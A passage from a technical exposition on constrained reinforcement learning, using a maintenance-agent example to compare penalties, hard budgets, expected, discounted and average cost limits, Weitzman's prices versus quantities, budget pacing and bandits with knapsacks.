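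All the penalties so far apply to every unit of impact, including those within the budget. The owner could instead penalize only the impact that exceeds the budget. In the heating example, suppose that the first 5 units of impact carry no penalty and each further unit lowers the score by λ. The patch keeps its utility of 0.3, while replacing the system scores 1 − 5λ, so the agent chooses the patch whenever λ is above 0.14. The owner doesn't have to find a precise value, because λ has no upper limit.

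An agent that acts step by step needs to know its running total to respond to such a charge, just as it does with a hard budget. A reward that ignores the total can't have the same effect. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a similar result for the task of maximising one reward while keeping another above a threshold. Except in trivial cases, such as a threshold that every policy meets, no single reward based only on the current state and action ranks all policies in the same order as the task does.

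For example, one maintenance policy might average 100 quick jobs and gain 500 hours, while another averages 101 and gains 950. An owner with a strict expected budget of 100 jobs must prefer the first. With a penalty weight of 9 per job, the policies score −400 and 41, so the second scores higher.

Skalse and Abate acknowledge that the result depends on requiring the reward to rank all policies. If only the top policy matters, then for any policy that doesn't randomise or depend on the past, some reward makes it the best. They require the full ranking because training on complex tasks rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the flawed policies that training does find.

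Adding the running total to the state gets around their result. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, let the agent see its cost so far and charge it as follows:

1. While the total is within the budget, the agent receives its ordinary reward.
2. At the step that takes the total over the budget, it pays λ times the *whole* total, including the part that was free until then.
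3. At every later step, it pays λ times that step's cost.

A run that stays within the budget therefore keeps its full reward, and a run that goes over pays λ for every unit of cost from the beginning. Jiang and colleagues prove that if λ is infinite, the best policy is also the best one that keeps every possible run within the budget. With a finite λ, they guarantee that the chance of going over is at most α whenever

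λ ≥ (best reward with no limit − best reward when every run stays within the budget) ÷ (α × budget).

For the maintenance agent with its original gains of 0 to 10 hours, the best reward is 5,000 hours with no limit and about 947 with a hard budget of 100. To keep the chance of overspending to 5%, the formula gives a λ of (5,000 − 947) ÷ (0.05 × 100), or about 811 hours per unit. For 1%, it gives about 4,053.

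These thresholds are sufficient but far higher than this agent needs. At λ = 10, the job that breaks the budget adds a penalty of 1,010 hours. Each later quick job adds a penalty of 10 hours, and none can gain more than that. The agent will never go over the budget, and it will plan its 100 quick jobs exactly as it would under a hard limit. An ordinary penalty weight of 10 on every unit would stop the agent from working quickly at all.

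Jiang and colleagues give a separate threshold for when only the *average* cost must stay within the budget. It divides the same difference in reward by the gap between the budget and the highest average cost an agent can reach in runs that stay within budget. The maintenance agent can have a cost of exactly 100 in every run, so the gap is zero and the formula gives no finite threshold, even though a λ of 10 works.

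The form of the penalty determines which kind of limit it enforces. If every run that exceeds the budget gets the same penalty, regardless of the size of the excess, the best policy is also the best one under some limit on the probability of exceeding the budget. If the penalty is proportional to the excess, the best policy is also the best one under some limit on the average excess. In both cases λ sets the limit, which shrinks to zero as λ grows.

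*CSPO* (2026) explains that a smooth penalty, such as one on the square of the excess, generally reproduces a limit exactly only as its weight goes to infinity. Suppose the maintenance agent's penalty is λ times the square of its average excess over 100. The agent averages about 104.5 quick jobs at λ = 1 and about 100.5 at λ = 10, because the penalty barely rises over the first fraction of a unit above the budget. If the penalty is instead proportional to the average excess, any λ above 9 holds the average at 100. This threshold is the Lagrange multiplier from the original problem, but the owner only has to set λ above it instead of matching it exactly.

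The required penalty can also be very large if the agent discounts the future. Massiani and colleagues study systems without randomness in which the agent must never enter a set of failure states, such as those with a negative remaining budget. They prove that some finite penalty for failure makes the agent safe and as productive as safety allows, and that any larger penalty does too. However, the required penalty grows exponentially with the time between the point where failure becomes unavoidable and the failure itself. With γ = 0.99 and a delay of 500 steps, discounting shrinks the penalty to about 1/152 of its size at that point. An agent that discounts more heavily may need an even larger penalty, and Massiani and colleagues warn that in practice very large penalties can make learning unstable or discourage exploration.

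Jiang and colleagues tested their method on a small grid in which a robot had to reach a goal without crossing too many pits. Penalty weights of 1, 5 and 10 all worked well, while 0.001 was little better than no penalty. They acknowledge that each new environment may need its own starting weight. Their algorithm lowers this weight during training if the agent is too cautious.

A larger experiment directly compared the two ways of penalizing side effects. In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) trained agents to play Craftax, a survival game in which killing harmless animals is an easy way to get food. The goal was at most one such killing per game. One agent had a fixed penalty for each killing, and another had a learned multiplier that limited the average number of killings. A third could see its running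 total and lost nearly all credit for its score once it had killed more than one animal. Their average scores were similar, at 35.3, 34.3 and 34.2. The first killed more than one animal in 13.8% of games, the second in 1.3% and the third in 0.4%.

Singh and colleagues also gave the running total to agents with an ordinary fixed penalty, and this made almost no difference. The theory predicts this, because when every killing carries the same penalty, the number so far doesn't affect whether the next one is worthwhile. In a second task, with a limit on harvesting wood, the agent with the overspending penalty exceeded its budget of one violation in 10% of games, compared with 55% for the agent with the learned multiplier. Singh and colleagues regard that task as a weaker test, partly because one of the training runs collapsed. All the results come from a single game, with three training runs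 per setting.

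## What a constrained Markov decision process limits over a long deployment

A learned multiplier can keep an agent's average cost near a stated limit, but it doesn't give any single deployment a lifetime budget. The damage an agent can do over a long run depends on how the designer adds up the cost, usually as the expected total, the expected total with later steps discounted, or the long-run average per step.

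The owner of the maintenance agent could therefore state the limit as a total of 100 units of wear, a discounted total of 10 with γ = 0.99, or an average of 0.1 a day. An agent that has a one-in-ten chance of working quickly each day meets all three limits. Some other policies meet one of them and cause far more wear over the same 1,000 days.

| Limit | A policy that meets it | Quick jobs in 1,000 days |
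|---|---|---|
| Expected total of 100 | Draw once on the first morning, with a one-in-ten chance of working quickly every day | 1,000 in one run out of ten, otherwise 0 |
| Discounted total of 10 | Work carefully for 230 days, then quickly every day | 770 |
| Long-run average of 0.1 a day | Work quickly for 1,000 days, then carefully for ever | 1,000 |
| Anytime budget of 100 | Stop quick work when the count reaches 100 | 100 |

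The maintenance agent wouldn't choose any of the first three policies, because they ignore the size of each day's gain. But if its task rewarded one of them, the limit wouldn't rule that policy out.

### An expected total

At λ = 9, the maintenance agent exactly meets an expected budget of 100, but about 47% of its runs end above 100, and about one in 60 ends above 120.

These overruns are modest because each quick job does only one unit of damage, and good and bad luck largely even out over 1,000 days. Overruns can be much larger in other tasks. In McMahan and Zhu's two-step example, the agent first incurs a cost of B/(2δ) with probability δ, whatever it does, which adds B/2 to the expected total. It can then take an action that costs B and earns a large reward. The best policy under an expected budget of B takes this action half the time, which adds the other B/2. With probability δ/2,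 the run ends with a total cost of B/(2δ) + B.

If B is 100 and δ is 0.01, the first cost is 5,000 and one run in 200 ends with a total cost of 5,100, which is 51 times the budget. If δ is 0.001, one run in 2,000 ends with a total cost of 50,100. The overrun can be arbitrarily large if it is rare enough.

The agent in this example can't avoid the first cost, so when δ is small no policy could stay within the budget in every run. But an agent can also choose to take such a risk. Suppose the maintenance agent can flush the whole pipe system on the first morning, which saves 500 hours. The flush usually causes no wear, but one time in 100 it causes 5,000 units. Its expected wear is 50 units, so it saves 10 hours per expected unit, slightly more than the best quick jobs. Under an expected budget of 100, the best plan is to flush the system and use the other 50 units on quick jobs. This saves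 987.5 hours on average, compared with 950 without the flush. The dual update would settle at λ = 9.5, which penalizes the flush by 475 hours, less than the 500 it saves.

The flush wrecks one building in 100. In that building the agent still does about 50 quick jobs afterwards, because λ stays at 9.5. An agent with an anytime budget of 100 would never flush the system.

Setting a stricter expected limit doesn't reliably prevent overspending. With δ = 1/2, McMahan and Zhu's example is the two-day job from the discussion of hard budgets. In that job, an agent that remembers the first day's damage earns the reward half the time and never overspends. Under an expected limit, the agent stops overspending only when the limit falls to B/2, at which point it never takes the second action and earns nothing.

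A limit on the *probability* of going over budget doesn't limit how far over a run can go. If the owner allows 1% of runs to end above 100, those runs can end at any level. Once an agent has passed 100, the limit gives it no reason to avoid further damage, because the run already counts as an overrun. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL*, call limits on averages and probabilities soft constraints, and instead study a budget that must hold within each episode.

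### A discounted total

With γ = 0.99, a cost of 0.1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. A discounted limit of 10 therefore allows 1,000 units of damage over 10,000 steps and 10,000 units over 100,000 steps. Because discounting shrinks distant costs so much, a single action 1,000 steps from now could do 230,000 units of damage without exceeding the limit.

If the agent behaves the same way throughout its deployment, a discounted limit at least restricts the rate of damage, to the limit multiplied by 1 − γ, which here is 0.1 a step. But this fails if the agent's behaviour changes. An agent that works carefully for 230 days and then quickly every day forever has a discounted total of about 9.9, so it meets the limit, yet it eventually does ten times as much damage per day as the owner intended.

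An agent that discounts its gains at the same rate gets nothing from putting off quick jobs, because waiting shrinks the gains as much as the costs. The problem is worse when the harm appears later than the gain. Suppose the sensors in the building detect wear 100 days after the job that caused it. Each quick job then adds only 0.37 to the discounted total at the time the agent does it, and the limit of 10 allows about 273 quick jobs in 1,000 days. If the delay is 230 days, the limit allows a quick job every day. The dual update wouldn't correct this, because the discounted cost is still within the limit.

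A higher discount factor reduces the problem. On the last of 1,000 days, a unit of wear counts for 37% of its full value if γ is 0.999, and for about 90% if γ is 0.9999. To choose a suitable γ, the designer has to know roughly how long the agent will work, and a γ closer to one usually makes learning harder.

Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2023) argue in *ACPO* that discounted cost limits push training towards policies that are safe in the short term but not in the long term. Their method directly limits the average cost per step. They compared it with several discounted methods (γ = 0.999) on simulated tasks that included a point-like agent and a four-legged robot. On one task with the four-legged robot, their method earned 41% more average reward than Constrained Policy Optimization, a standard discounted method, and stayed within the limit. Two other standard methods, adapted with a Lagrange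 multiplier, earned the least on four of the tasks and still broke the limit.

These results favour training an agent on the average when its owner will judge it on the average. They are weaker evidence about long deployments, because each test run lasted only 1,000 steps. On the two most complex tasks, Agnihotri and colleagues' own method also exceeded the limit.

### A long-run average

The long-run average cost is the total cost over N steps divided by N, as N goes to infinity. Limiting it restricts the average rate of damage but not the total. With a limit of 0.1 units a day, the agent may do 100 units of damage in 1,000 days and 1,000 units in 10,000 days. Any finite burst of damage also disappears from the average. An agent that does 1,000 quick, damaging jobs and then works forever without causing damage has a long-run average of zero.

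Even a limit of zero on the long-run average doesn't cap the total. Suppose an agent does one quick job on each of days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. Its average number of quick jobs per day falls towards zero, but the total reaches 100 after 10,000 days and 1,000 after a million.

A limit on average damage suits damage that gets repaired. If a plumber repairs one unit of wear on a building's pipes every ten days, a limit of 0.1 units a day on average keeps the damage from outpacing the repairs in the long run. If nobody repairs the pipes and they burst soon after 100 units of wear, no average limit above zero is safe forever.

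### Learning under an average limit

An agent that learns during deployment will make mistakes before it finds a good policy, so researchers measure how these mistakes add up. *Regret* is the total reward the agent loses compared with the best policy that meets the limit. *Cumulative violation* is how far its total cost so far exceeds its total allowance. For example, an agent allowed 0.1 quick jobs a day has a total allowance of 1,000 over 10,000 days, so if it does 1,030, its cumulative violation is 30.

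Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, study an agent that works in a single endless run and doesn't know in advance how its actions affect the world. They prove that under their method, regret and cumulative constraint violation both grow no faster than the square root of the number of steps T, apart from some slower-growing factors. No method can do better on both at once, and theirs is the first in this setting to achieve this rate with a reasonable amount of computation.

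This guarantee makes the excess per step shrink towards zero, but the total excess may grow forever. If the constant in the bound were 1, the total could reach 100 units after 10,000 steps and 1,000 after a million. The real constant is larger and depends partly on the square of the number of states. The new bound is still a large improvement on the one in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers. That bound grows as T^(2/3), so with a constant of 1 it would allow an excess of 10,000 units after a million steps.

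The earlier method was slower because it kept changing the multiplier. It divides the T steps into K episodes of H steps each and updates λ after every episode. The agent's cost in one episode can miss the allowance by as much as H, so with a step size of η, one update can move λ by as much as ηH. The standard analysis limits the resulting loss to

λ²/(2η) + ηKH²/2.

The first term is large if λ moves to the right value too slowly, and the second is large if λ moves in jumps that are too big. The best choice of η brings the sum to λH√K, which equals λ√(HT) because T = KH. If H were fixed, this loss would grow only as √T. But the agent plans only to the end of each episode and loses a little at each of the T/H boundaries, so H has to grow with T. The best choice is H = T^(1/3), which makes both losses grow as T^(2/3).

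Each change in λ also changes the reward the agent is trying to maximise, so its estimates of each state's value shift even when it has learned nothing new about the world. The best methods for unconstrained problems depend on these estimates changing slowly.

Yu and colleagues avoid this by adding the cumulative violation so far, z, to the state, a form of state augmentation. They then score each step as

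r + Φ(z) − Φ(next z),

where r is the ordinary reward. Φ is zero when z is zero or less, Λz²/(2W) when z is between 0 and W, and a straight line with slope Λ beyond that. The slope of Φ acts as the penalty for one more unit of cost. It is zero while the agent is within its allowance, rises in proportion to the excess, and levels off at Λ. The penalty still changes, but the scoring rule doesn't, and the agent can work out the next z from the present one by simple arithmetic. The only thing left to learn is how its actions affect the world.

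Suppose the maintenance agent has an allowance of 0.1 a day for 10,000 days and already knows how the gains are distributed. The paper's formulas assume rewards between 0 and 1. Dividing the gains by 10 to fit that range makes the right penalty 0.9 instead of 9. The formulas set W to √T = 100 and Λ to 2 divided by the slack that the safest policy leaves under the limit. That slack is 0.1 here, so Λ is 20. The penalty for one more quick job is then 20z/100 = 0.2z, which reaches 0.9 when z is 4.5. The agent's excess therefore climbs to about 4.5 units and stays near there. Over a million days, W is 1,000, so the penalty rises a tenth as fast and the excess settles near 45. The excess grows tenfold when the number of days grows a hundredfold, as a square-root bound would suggest.

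Yu and colleagues tested the method on a small problem with eight states and two actions for 32,000 steps. Its constraint violation grew more slowly than time, while that of two earlier methods grew in proportion to time. The method needs a full list of states, and the owner has to supply the length of the run, T, in advance. Its computing time grows as T^2.5, so doubling T multiplies it by about 5.7.

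The proof also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from states that it would leave permanently under every policy. This excludes a room with a vase that the agent may preserve or break, because nothing can restore a broken vase. The theorem therefore doesn't cover avoidable, irreversible damage, which is one of the main reasons to want a lifetime budget. Some earlier methods keep the cumulative violation nearly constant, but they assume that every policy keeps returning to every state, which rules out irreversible damage.

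Meeting an average limit exactly takes much more data than meeting it approximately. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2026) studies an agent that can test any action in a simulator. If the agent may exceed the limit by a small error ε, the number of tests grows as 1/ε². If it may not exceed the limit at all, the number grows as 1/(ε²ζ²), where ζ is the slack that the safest policy leaves. Wei and colleagues prove that the extra factor of 1/ζ² is unavoidable.

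If the maintenance agent's allowance is 0.1 a day, ζ is 0.1, so strict compliance takes about 100 times as many tests. With an allowance of 0.01 a day, it takes about 10,000 times as many. The method outputs a random mixture of policies that meets the limit on average, but some of those policies may exceed it.

### Violations that may not cancel

Yu and colleagues' measure of violation, like those in most older results, lets underspending offset overspending. In the earlier example of oscillation, λ alternated between 8.5 and 9.5, with expected costs of 150 and 50. If the owner alternates between these two agents across 100 buildings, the excess of 50 in half the buildings cancels the saving of 50 in the others, so the cumulative violation is zero. A *strong* measure, which adds up only the overruns, gives 50 × 50 = 2,500. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured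 Constrained MDPs* (2026) adds that even requiring zero cumulative violation is different from requiring safety in every episode.

Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, give the control of a power grid and automated anaesthesia as cases where harms don't cancel. A patient who receives too much anaesthetic is not helped by another patient receiving too little. Their method learns over many episodes with a learned multiplier and two additions:

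- **A shrinking safety margin.** The agent trains against a stricter limit than the real one. The difference is large at first, when the agent knows little, and shrinks as it learns.
- **Terms that damp oscillation.** The agent gets a small bonus for keeping some randomness in its choices, and each update pulls the multiplier slightly towards zero. Both effects fade over time.

Earlier methods also used safety margins, but those margins only had to cover the total error across episodes. If overruns can't cancel, the margin has to be large enough in each episode, so Zuo and colleagues make it shrink no faster than the errors do. They prove that the strong violation then stays nearly constant however many episodes there are. In comparable earlier methods, it could grow as T^(6/7) or T^0.93, where T is now the number of episodes. Zuo and colleagues also prove that the policy itself converges,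 so the owner can deploy the final version instead of an average of all the versions.

This caution reduces the agent's reward. Its regret can grow as T^(5/6), which is close to proportional to T, while methods that let the strong violation grow as √T can also limit regret to √T.

The measure can also miss overruns of a lifetime budget. Zuo and colleagues compare the limit with each policy's *expected* cost, so a policy under the limit no longer offsets one over it, but a policy's low-cost runs can still offset its high-cost runs. The maintenance agent at λ = 9 has no strong violation, even though 47% of its runs end above 100.

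### When the best plan changes halfway

Planners usually rely on Bellman's principle, which holds that if a plan is best from the start, the rest of it is also best from any later state it reaches. This principle can fail under an expected or average limit. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) discusses an example that Haviv published in 1996. The example is abstract, but it could describe an agent whose owner tosses a coin to decide which of two buildings the agent will look after.

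In the old building, leaks occur on 20% of days whatever the agent does, and the work earns nothing. In the new building, the agent can work gently and earn $10 a day, with leaks on at most 5% of days, or work fast and earn $20 a day, with leaks on 10%. The owner allows leaks on at most 12.5% of days on average.

Before the coin toss, the agent has to plan to work gently in the new building, because planning to work fast there would make the average 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15%, which is over the limit. Once the agent is in the new building, fast work would cause leaks on only 10% of days, which is within the limit. The old building no longer matters, but the plan still requires gentle work because of leaks that might have happened there.

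Chong and colleagues reply that the original plan is still the best one for a different limit. To find this limit, subtract the old building's share from the original limit and divide by the chance of reaching the new building:

(0.125 − 0.5 × 0.2) ÷ 0.5 = 0.05.

The agent arrives in the new building with a limit of 5%, which only gentle work meets. If it planned again with the original 12.5% limit, it would work fast, and the average over both buildings would be 15%.

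Replanning causes the same problem in an ordinary long deployment. Suppose the maintenance agent makes a new plan each morning, and each plan allows an expected total of 100 from that day on. With 500 days left, it would do one job in five as a quick job, and with 100 days left, it would do every job that way. Over the 1,000 days, it would do about 330 quick jobs.

The adjusted limit can also become absurdly loose. In a second example from Chong and colleagues, someone who may win the lottery wants to be broke at most 30% of the time on average. Without a win, they will be broke 20% of the time if they live modestly and 40% of the time if they buy a yacht. With a win, they can save the money or squander it. If the chance of winning is 1%, the limit after a win is

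(0.3 − 0.99 × 0.2) ÷ 0.01 = 10.2.

This would allow the winner to be broke 1,020% of the time, which is no limit at all, because winning is so unlikely that what happens afterwards barely affects the average. The best plan is therefore to squander the money. The flush that wrecks one building in 100 stays within the expected budget for the same reason.

Haviv proposed requiring each run to meet the limit with probability one. That would stop the lottery winner from squandering the money. But no policy can meet this requirement in Haviv's coin-toss example, because half of all runs end up in the old building, where leaks occur on 20% of days.

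Chong and colleagues therefore recommend limiting only what the agent's decisions can affect. In the example, the 12.5% limit would apply to gentle and fast work in the new building but not to the old building. The agent would then plan from the start to work fast in the new building, and would still choose to do so when it got there.

A lifetime budget avoids part of the difficulty without this change. The remaining budget falls only by the costs the agent has incurred, not by costs it might have incurred in another run. If the agent's state includes the remaining budget, the agent can plan again every morning and reach the same plan. Two agents in identical buildings may behave differently on day 500 because one has 60 units left and the other has 40. This difference makes sense if the damage is still there, but not if somebody has repaired it.

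Chong and colleagues' recommendation suits an owner who wants to judge the agent's choices, but not one whose pipes will burst soon after 100 units of wear, whatever causes it. If the heating alone could cause 60 units, a 100-unit limit that excluded the heating's wear would still let the agent add another 100. If the limit includes the heating's wear, and that wear might exceed 100 units, no policy can guarantee staying within the limit.

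## What happens when the length, scale or value of the work is misjudged

The owner of the maintenance agent chose a penalty weight of 9 and a budget of 100, assuming that one agent would work for 1,000 days with gains of 0 to 10 hours a day. If any part of that assumption is wrong, a fixed penalty weight leads to the wrong amount of damage, and a fixed budget leads to the wrong amount of useful work.

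### The two kinds of error

The table shows the average results of a few wrong assumptions, for the case where an agent with a budget discovers the true figures in time to plan with them.

| What happens | Quick jobs at λ = 9 | Hours gained at λ = 9 | Quick jobs with a cap of 100 | Hours gained with a cap of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | 100 | 950 | 100 | 947 |
| Gains run from 1 to 11 hours | 200 | 2,000 | 100 | 1,047 |
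| Gains run from 0 to 8 hours | 0 | 0 | 100 | 758 |
| The work lasts 10,000 days | 1,000 | 9,500 | 100 | 995 |
| Ten copies work for 1,000 days | 1,000 | 9,500 | 1,000 | 9,470 |

If each unit of wear takes nine hours to repair, the penalty is set correctly in every row. When gains rise to between 1 and 11 hours, the agent with the penalty is 200 hours ahead after repairs, and the agent with the budget is about 150 hours ahead. When gains fall to between 0 and 8 hours, the agent with the budget still uses all of it, because it gains nothing by leaving any unused, and the repairs take 142 hours more than the quick work saved.

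If the pipes burst soon after 100 units, the cap is right for a single building. The agent with a penalty term wrecks the building if gains rise or the work lasts 10,000 days. If gains fall, it gives up 758 hours to prevent harmless wear.

A capped agent can also plan badly. Suppose gains rise to between 1 and 11 hours, but the agent keeps using the rule suited to gains of 0 to 10. Its threshold starts too low, so its budget runs out after about 630 days and it gains roughly 1,020 hours instead of 1,047. An agent that plans for 1,000 days but is shut down after 500 will have done about 50 quick jobs and gained 475 hours, when it could have gained nearly 900 by planning for the right date.

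### Weitzman's comparison

Economists have studied this choice since Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, asked whether a planner should control something like pollution by setting a price or by ordering a quantity. With perfect information the two are equivalent, given the usual assumptions about the shape of the curves. Weitzman therefore assumes that the planner is uncertain:

- The planner must name one price or one quantity in advance and live with it for some time.
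- The producer finds out its own costs and responds to a price by maximising its profit.
- Surprises about the producer's costs are unrelated to surprises about the benefits.
- Near the best quantity, the cost of one more unit and the benefit of one more unit both change along roughly straight lines. A surprise moves a line up or down without changing its slope.

For the maintenance agent, the good being produced is wear avoided. Its cost is the hours of quick work that the agent gives up, and its benefit is the harm that doesn't happen. In these terms, Weitzman's formula is

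advantage of a price over a quantity ≈ (σ² / 2v²) × (v − h).

Here σ² is the variance of the surprise in the gains, v is how fast the value of one more quick job falls as the agent does more of them, and h is how fast the harm from one more unit of wear rises. A price is better than a quantity when v is larger than h, and worse when h is larger.

Going from 100 quick jobs to 200 lowers the value of the last one from 9 hours to 8, so v is 0.01. If the gains are equally likely to shift up or down by one hour, σ² is 1, and the advantage of a price over a cap is 5,000 × (0.01 − h) hours. If every unit of wear does nine hours of harm, h is zero and the price is better by 50 hours. If the harm per unit rises steadily, from nothing for the first unit to 9 hours for the hundredth and 18 for the two-hundredth, h is 0.09 and the cap is better by 400 hours. If pipes burst at a particular level of wear,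 h is far larger around that point, but the formula assumes straight lines and so does not fit a sudden jump.

Uncertainty about the harm itself doesn't appear in the formula because it makes a cap and a price worse by the same amount. An owner who is unsure how much damage a unit of wear does therefore has no reason, on that ground alone, to prefer a cap. This changes if surprises about the harm are linked to surprises about the value of the work. A cold winter, for example, might make quick repairs more valuable and the pipes more fragile. The priced agent would then do more quick jobs when each one did more harm, and Weitzman shows that this kind of link favours a cap.

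Weitzman also thought that a price could go disastrously wrong in more situations than a quantity could. The price's disadvantage grows without limit as h increases, or as v approaches zero while h does not. An agent whose quick jobs all save exactly 4 hours has a v of zero, which is why a tiny change in λ took it from doing no quick jobs to doing 1,000.

Weitzman considered only a single price or a single quantity, because they are simple and widely used, but the owner can use both. An agent with a penalty of 9 hours per unit and a limit of 100 does no quick jobs when gains fall to between 0 and 8, and at most 100 when they rise.

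### Ten copies

Ten agents that are each capped at 100 units of damage can do 1,000 units in total. This is what the owner intended if each agent looks after a different building with its own pipes, since no building takes more than 100. But if all ten leave stray records in the same customer database, that database can take 1,000.

The database owner could give each copy a cap of 10, but this wastes budget when some copies have better uses for it than others. Suppose five copies have gains of 0 to 10 hours and five have gains of 0 to 5. With 10 units each, they gain about 745 hours in total. If they share one account of 100 units and all compare their gains with the same price, the first five copies do nearly all the quick jobs and the total rises to about 990 hours. Weitzman recommends this arrangement, at least in theory, for many producers of the same thing, with the total fixed by command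 and divided up by a price. The copies would need a common ledger, and each would have to reserve its unit before starting a job so that two copies couldn't spend the last one.

The ten buildings should keep separate caps rather than share them, because reducing wear in one does nothing for the pipes in another. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* adds tradable permits to Weitzman's comparison and finds that permits are never the most efficient instrument when the benefits of controlling each good are independent.

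### Adjusting the price during the work

Weitzman noted that the comparison no longer matters if planners can adjust their instruments continually and producers respond at once. Online advertising comes close to this. An advertiser with a fixed budget enters thousands of auctions a day without knowing what later ones will offer. Balseiro and Gur's *Learning in Repeated Auctions with Budgets* (2019) studies *adaptive pacing*, in which the advertiser adjusts its bids according to what it has spent so far. In an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, an advertiser that puts a price of μ on each dollar of budget should bid the item's value divided by 1 + μ. After each auction, it makes a dual update to μ, raising it if it spent more than its per-auction target and lowering it if it spent less.

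The maintenance agent can do the same with a daily target of 100/1,000 = 0.1 units, adding η × (units used − 0.1) to λ after each day's work. When every quick job saved 4 hours, a daily update like this left the agent four units over its budget. Pacing adds a hard stop, so the agent works quickly only if it has at least one unit left. Suppose λ starts at 9, η is 0.1 and the gains turn out to range from 1 to 11 hours. While λ climbs to 10, the agent uses about ten units more than its target, so the budget runs out about 100 days early. The agent gains about 1,040 hours, close to the 1,047 of an agent that knew the new gains from the start. A larger η would correct λ sooner but would make it vary more from day to day.

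*The Best of Many Worlds* (Balseiro, Lu and Mirrokni, 2020) shows that a general version of this method never uses up its budget too early, whatever order the opportunities come in. The maintenance agent can't overspend by much because every unit spent above the target raises λ by 0.1, and the agent won't work quickly once λ is above 11 hours, the largest possible gain. Starting from 9, λ can rise by only about 2.1 before quick work stops, so the agent can never be more than about 21 units ahead of its target, and its budget will last at least 790 days.

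If each day's opportunities come independently from the same unknown distribution and the budget grows in proportion to the number of days T, the method's regret against a planner who knew everything in advance grows no faster than the square root of T. No method can improve on that rate without further assumptions. If the opportunities can change arbitrarily, the method guarantees only a fixed fraction of the best possible reward.

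### Learning what the work costs

The maintenance agent sees each day's gain before it chooses, but many agents learn what an action is worth, and how much of each resource it uses, only after taking it. *Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) models this with a learner that repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of actions. Each action gives a random reward and uses random amounts of one or more resources, and the process stops when the total use of any resource exceeds its budget. The number of steps is known, and the model treats time as another resource.

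The best plan may need a mixture of actions. Suppose one way of working wears down the pipes and another wears down the wiring. Each job earns 1 and does one unit of damage, and the damage budget is 100 units for the pipes and 100 for the wiring. An agent that uses only one method can earn 100, while one that alternates between them can earn 200.

One of their two algorithms keeps a price for each resource and raises it as the resource runs down. At each step it estimates the reward and cost of every action and picks the one that looks most cost-effective. With m actions, a smallest budget of B and a best achievable reward of OPT, its regret is at most about

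√(m × OPT) + OPT × √(m/B),

apart from logarithmic factors. With ten actions and a budget of 100, the second term alone is 32% of the best reward. With a budget of 10,000 it is 3%. A small budget gives the agent little room to experiment, because every experiment uses some of it.

The algorithm encourages exploration by using a high estimate of each action's reward and a low estimate of its cost. This is reasonable for money, since the budget still limits the total, but it is a poor approach for an agent whose experiments might break something. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing*, use a deliberately high estimate of cost instead. Their program chooses which language model should attempt each task under a fixed budget. It learns the charge for a call only when the call ends, so one very long answer can use up everything left for later tasks. The program scores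 each model by its estimated chance of success minus a weight times the high cost estimate, and it adjusts the weight according to actual spending and the budget left per remaining task. At the tightest budgets they tested, it solved an average of 216 problems from a mathematics benchmark, more than twice as many as the best alternative they implemented.

### When conditions keep changing

An agent with a fixed budget has to decide whether to spend it now or save it for more valuable work. Suppose it has 100 units, and each quick job uses one. Every job saves 1 hour for the first 500 days, and after that every job saves either 10 hours or nothing. If the agent uses x units in the first 500 days, it falls 100 − x hours short of the best possible result if later jobs save nothing, and 9x hours short if they save 10 hours each. With x = 10 it falls 90 hours short either way, and any other choice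 makes one of the two outcomes worse. If the deployment and the budget are both ten times as large, the shortfall is 900 hours. When the value of jobs can change like this, worst-case regret grows in proportion to the deployment length T, provided the budget grows with it.

The owner can supply a forecast of how much of the budget the agent will need at each step. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025) call this a *spending plan* in *No-Regret Learning Under Adversarial Resource Constraints*. Platforms such as Google and Meta already predict such plans for advertisers. The agent may depart from the plan but must stay within the total budget. Stradi and colleagues prove that the agent's regret, compared with the best policy that keeps to the plan, grows at most as √T divided by the plan's smallest allowance for any step. For example, an owner who expects busier winters might allow 0.16 units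 a day on 500 winter days and 0.04 a day on the other 500. The winter allowance fits the work better than an even 0.1 a day would, but the regret bound is 2.5 times as large because the smallest allowance is 0.04 instead of 0.1.

Braverman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimally Pacing Budget Spending and Learning*, work out how far an agent can safely depart from a spending plan. They measure its regret against the best of a set of candidate rules whose running totals never differ from the plan's by more than D units. If the agent sees each gain before choosing and can spend fractions of a unit, its regret is at most proportional to D, with a small factor for the number of rules, however long the work lasts. They also prove that no method can do better. For example, a rule that works quickly only on odd days and one that works quickly only on even days both stay within about one unit of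 a plan that spends at a steady rate, so choosing between them loses very little. But if one rule uses all 100 units in the first 500 days and another uses them in the last 500, each is 50 units from the steady plan at the halfway point. That distance grows with the budget, which is why the dilemma between spending and saving can lead to such large regret.

### When the length is unknown

All these methods need to know how long the work will last, since the daily target is the budget divided by the number of days. Balseiro, Kroer and Kumar (2022), in *Online Resource Allocation under Horizon Uncertainty*, show how badly a guess can turn out. Suppose a deployment could last anywhere from 1,000 to 100,000 days:

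- If reward is proportional to spending, an agent that plans for 100,000 days and stops after 1,000 has used 1% of its budget and earned 1% of what it could have.
- If a tiny amount of spending earns nearly the full reward for the day, an agent that plans for 1,000 days and works for 100,000 has nothing left for 99% of the time and again earns about 1%.

The best single guess, 10,000 days, guarantees at most 10% across such cases. Planning for a short period and then restarting with a longer one doesn't help, because the agent has already used up the budget.

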